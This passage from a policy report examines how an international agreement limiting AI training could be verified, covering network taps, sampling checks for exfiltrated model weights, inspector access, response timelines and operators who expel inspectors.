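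### A tap at the boundary

External taps would give a later warning, because training can run entirely inside the site. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) write in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that their boundary device is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving unnoticed, and that it does not directly prevent the work itself. The device hashes everything that enters or leaves, rewrites parts of each data packet where an operator could hide a message, and changes the timing of packets so that it can't carry a message either.

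Cankaya and colleagues use the same sampling formula for the operator's records as for racks. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

A finished model is small compared with a busy site's output. On Cankaya's figures, 64 units send about 6.2 gigabytes a second, so the 812 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B equal a little over two minutes of ordinary traffic. If the operator disguised the model as answers to users and sent it out over one day, it would make up 0.15 percent of the traffic. The verifier would then need about 2,000 checks for a 95 percent chance of exposing it. Spread over 30 days, the model would make up 0.005 percent of the traffic, and the verifier would need about 59,000 checks for the same chance. These figures assume that records are of equal size and that the test detects every false one. They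 also assume that nobody carries the model out on a disk, so the design depends on guards and searches at the doors.

The training run is over by the time a model leaves, so a boundary tap could still keep the violator from using the model elsewhere but could not help other governments stop the run. The tap might give an earlier warning if the operator had to bring in the training text or send instructions from outside, but the operator could prepare both before the agreement took effect.

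### Where taps fall short

Internal taps give earlier evidence of training, but modern hardware sends more and more traffic over links that are hard to tap. The links inside an NVL72 rack are copper, which a splitter can't tap. Cankaya expects a tap that works on copper to require help from switch or chip manufacturers and at least a year of development before production. Google's TPU pods present a larger problem. Their optical links are hard to split, and some pods contain over 9,000 chips, so even a very large run could finish without its traffic leaving the pod. A verifier would then have to rely on the storage and external links.

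Diverting light can also cause faults. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta showing that some working links have little light to spare, and concludes that diverting 10 percent would measurably increase failures across a fleet. Diverting 5 percent is safer for the operator but gives the recorder a weaker signal. Encryption is another difficulty. The operator can usually save the keys and hand them over later, but some new NVIDIA systems keep keys inside the chips, where even the operator can't reach them.

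The components already exist. The German stock exchange uses dozens of devices that record traffic at full speed with precise timestamps, and Germany has approved a related type of network card for secret government networks. But Cankaya reports no pilot in an AI data center and recommends starting with a small demonstration on serving traffic. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their boundary device to take a small engineering team a few months. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about monitoring devices in general and expect operators could get around them until much more research is done.

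Network taps are a promising way to detect the kind of conversion that cameras can't, but a government that signed an agreement today would have to start with inspectors, cameras and seals.

### Keeping the operator's secrets

An inspection would expose relatively few of an operator's secrets. Harack and colleagues argue that a person walking through a data center could perceive little beyond the building's layout, equipment and connections, which are what inspectors come to check. The visitor would not see model parameters or users' conversations. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors at much more sensitive sites under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

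That comparison is encouraging, but it leaves out the risks of letting inspectors in. The layout of a leading company's network is valuable to competitors, and an inspector with a hidden device could do more than look. A site that also handles military work would be harder to open to inspectors, so Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI hardware away from sensitive facilities. They also note that a country could misuse challenge inspections to get into places it wanted to see for other reasons. Detailed rules can limit these risks, and the verification rules of the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear arms ran to 500 pages.

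Software checks require more access. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors read the operator's code for a limited time while measuring the chips' activity, to learn what permitted work looks like. A program could then compare new measurements with those without seeing any code. Because the inspectors would learn valuable secrets, they might have to live at the site for a while with restricted contact with their own country.

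An operator, conversely, might worry that the verifier's tap is secretly sending the operator's data abroad. Cankaya proposes that the operator put its own splitter on the line that carries the hashes to the verifier, recompute them from its own data and confirm that nothing else is on the line. Neither side then has to trust a chip that the other supplied. This protects the operator only if it can stop the connection when it finds something wrong, so the agreement has to state what happens after that. Otherwise an operator could use a claimed leak as an excuse to switch off the monitoring.

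### Acting before the run ends

Once a violation is detected, other governments have only the rest of the training run to confirm the evidence, agree on a response and carry it out. Evidence from seals and cameras helps here because governments can show it to each other. Harack and colleagues point out that governments sometimes withhold intelligence about a violation because disclosing it could expose a source.

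The table gives the chance that a visit exposes the violation with at least the stated number of days left in a 90-day run. It again assumes that visits happen every 30 days on average and that inspectors miss nothing.

| Time needed to respond | 1-day conversion | 19-day conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 87% | 93% |
| 60 days | 64% | 80% |
| 90 days | 3% | 47% |

Random visits would very probably find a one-day conversion before the training run ended, but they would be almost useless if sanctions need three months to have any effect. With weekly visits, the chance of leaving 60 days for a response would rise to 99 percent, but the chance of leaving the full 90 days would still be only 13 percent.

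A training run may also take much less than 90 days. At Lucid Computing's assumed speed, 228 racks would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, more than ten times the computation used to train Llama 3.1, and could match Llama 3.1's total in less than a week. If conversion took one day, the chance of any visit before a run that short ended would be about 23 percent.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets a much lower limit, prohibiting any training run above 10²⁴ operations. The same racks would cross it in just over four hours. In 17 hours they would match the computation used for DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. No government could respond in that time. A low limit makes a violation easier to prove, but it also means the racks could reach the forbidden result much sooner after conversion. An agreement with such a limit would have to rely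 on preventing the conversion or detecting preparations for it.

### When the operator expels the inspectors

A government that withdraws openly can send the inspectors home, cut the camera feeds and convert the fleet as fast as its technicians can work. If the fleet's network equipment is still on site, the other parties have one to eight days to respond before a large training run starts, plus the length of the run.

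Operators could make the break less clear. They might close the building, citing a coolant leak, a security scare or a dispute over one inspector's conduct as a pretext, and promise to reopen it in a week. A week is enough to replug every cable and probably to refit the network adapters. Diplomats could easily spend that long discussing whether the closure was legitimate.

Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could presume a party that refuses to cooperate has broken the rules, as they do in nuclear nonproliferation, or could define refusal itself as a violation. The agreement would then need a short deadline, perhaps 24 hours, for restoring access or a lost camera view. Harack and colleagues propose a similar rule for portable data centers, under which losing contact for a fixed number of seconds automatically requires a new inspection. An automatic rule would sometimes penalize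 an honest operator with a real emergency, so the first response should do little harm if mistaken, such as switching off the racks until inspectors return.

An operator that is leaving the agreement won't switch anything off, and inspectors can't force it to. Scher and colleagues write that methods for finding secret violations do not prevent open ones. To deal with open violations, they rely on diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, and beyond that on unspecified action to disrupt development. Governments could respond faster by agreeing on the sanctions in advance, but sanctions usually take months to work, and the conversion and the training run together may take less time than that.

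Scher and colleagues accept that leaving the chips in place may make this "breakout time" too short. If countries instead dismantled their AI chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the more permissive plan so that people could keep using existing models, and they are optimistic that good verification and governments willing to enforce the agreement would be enough.
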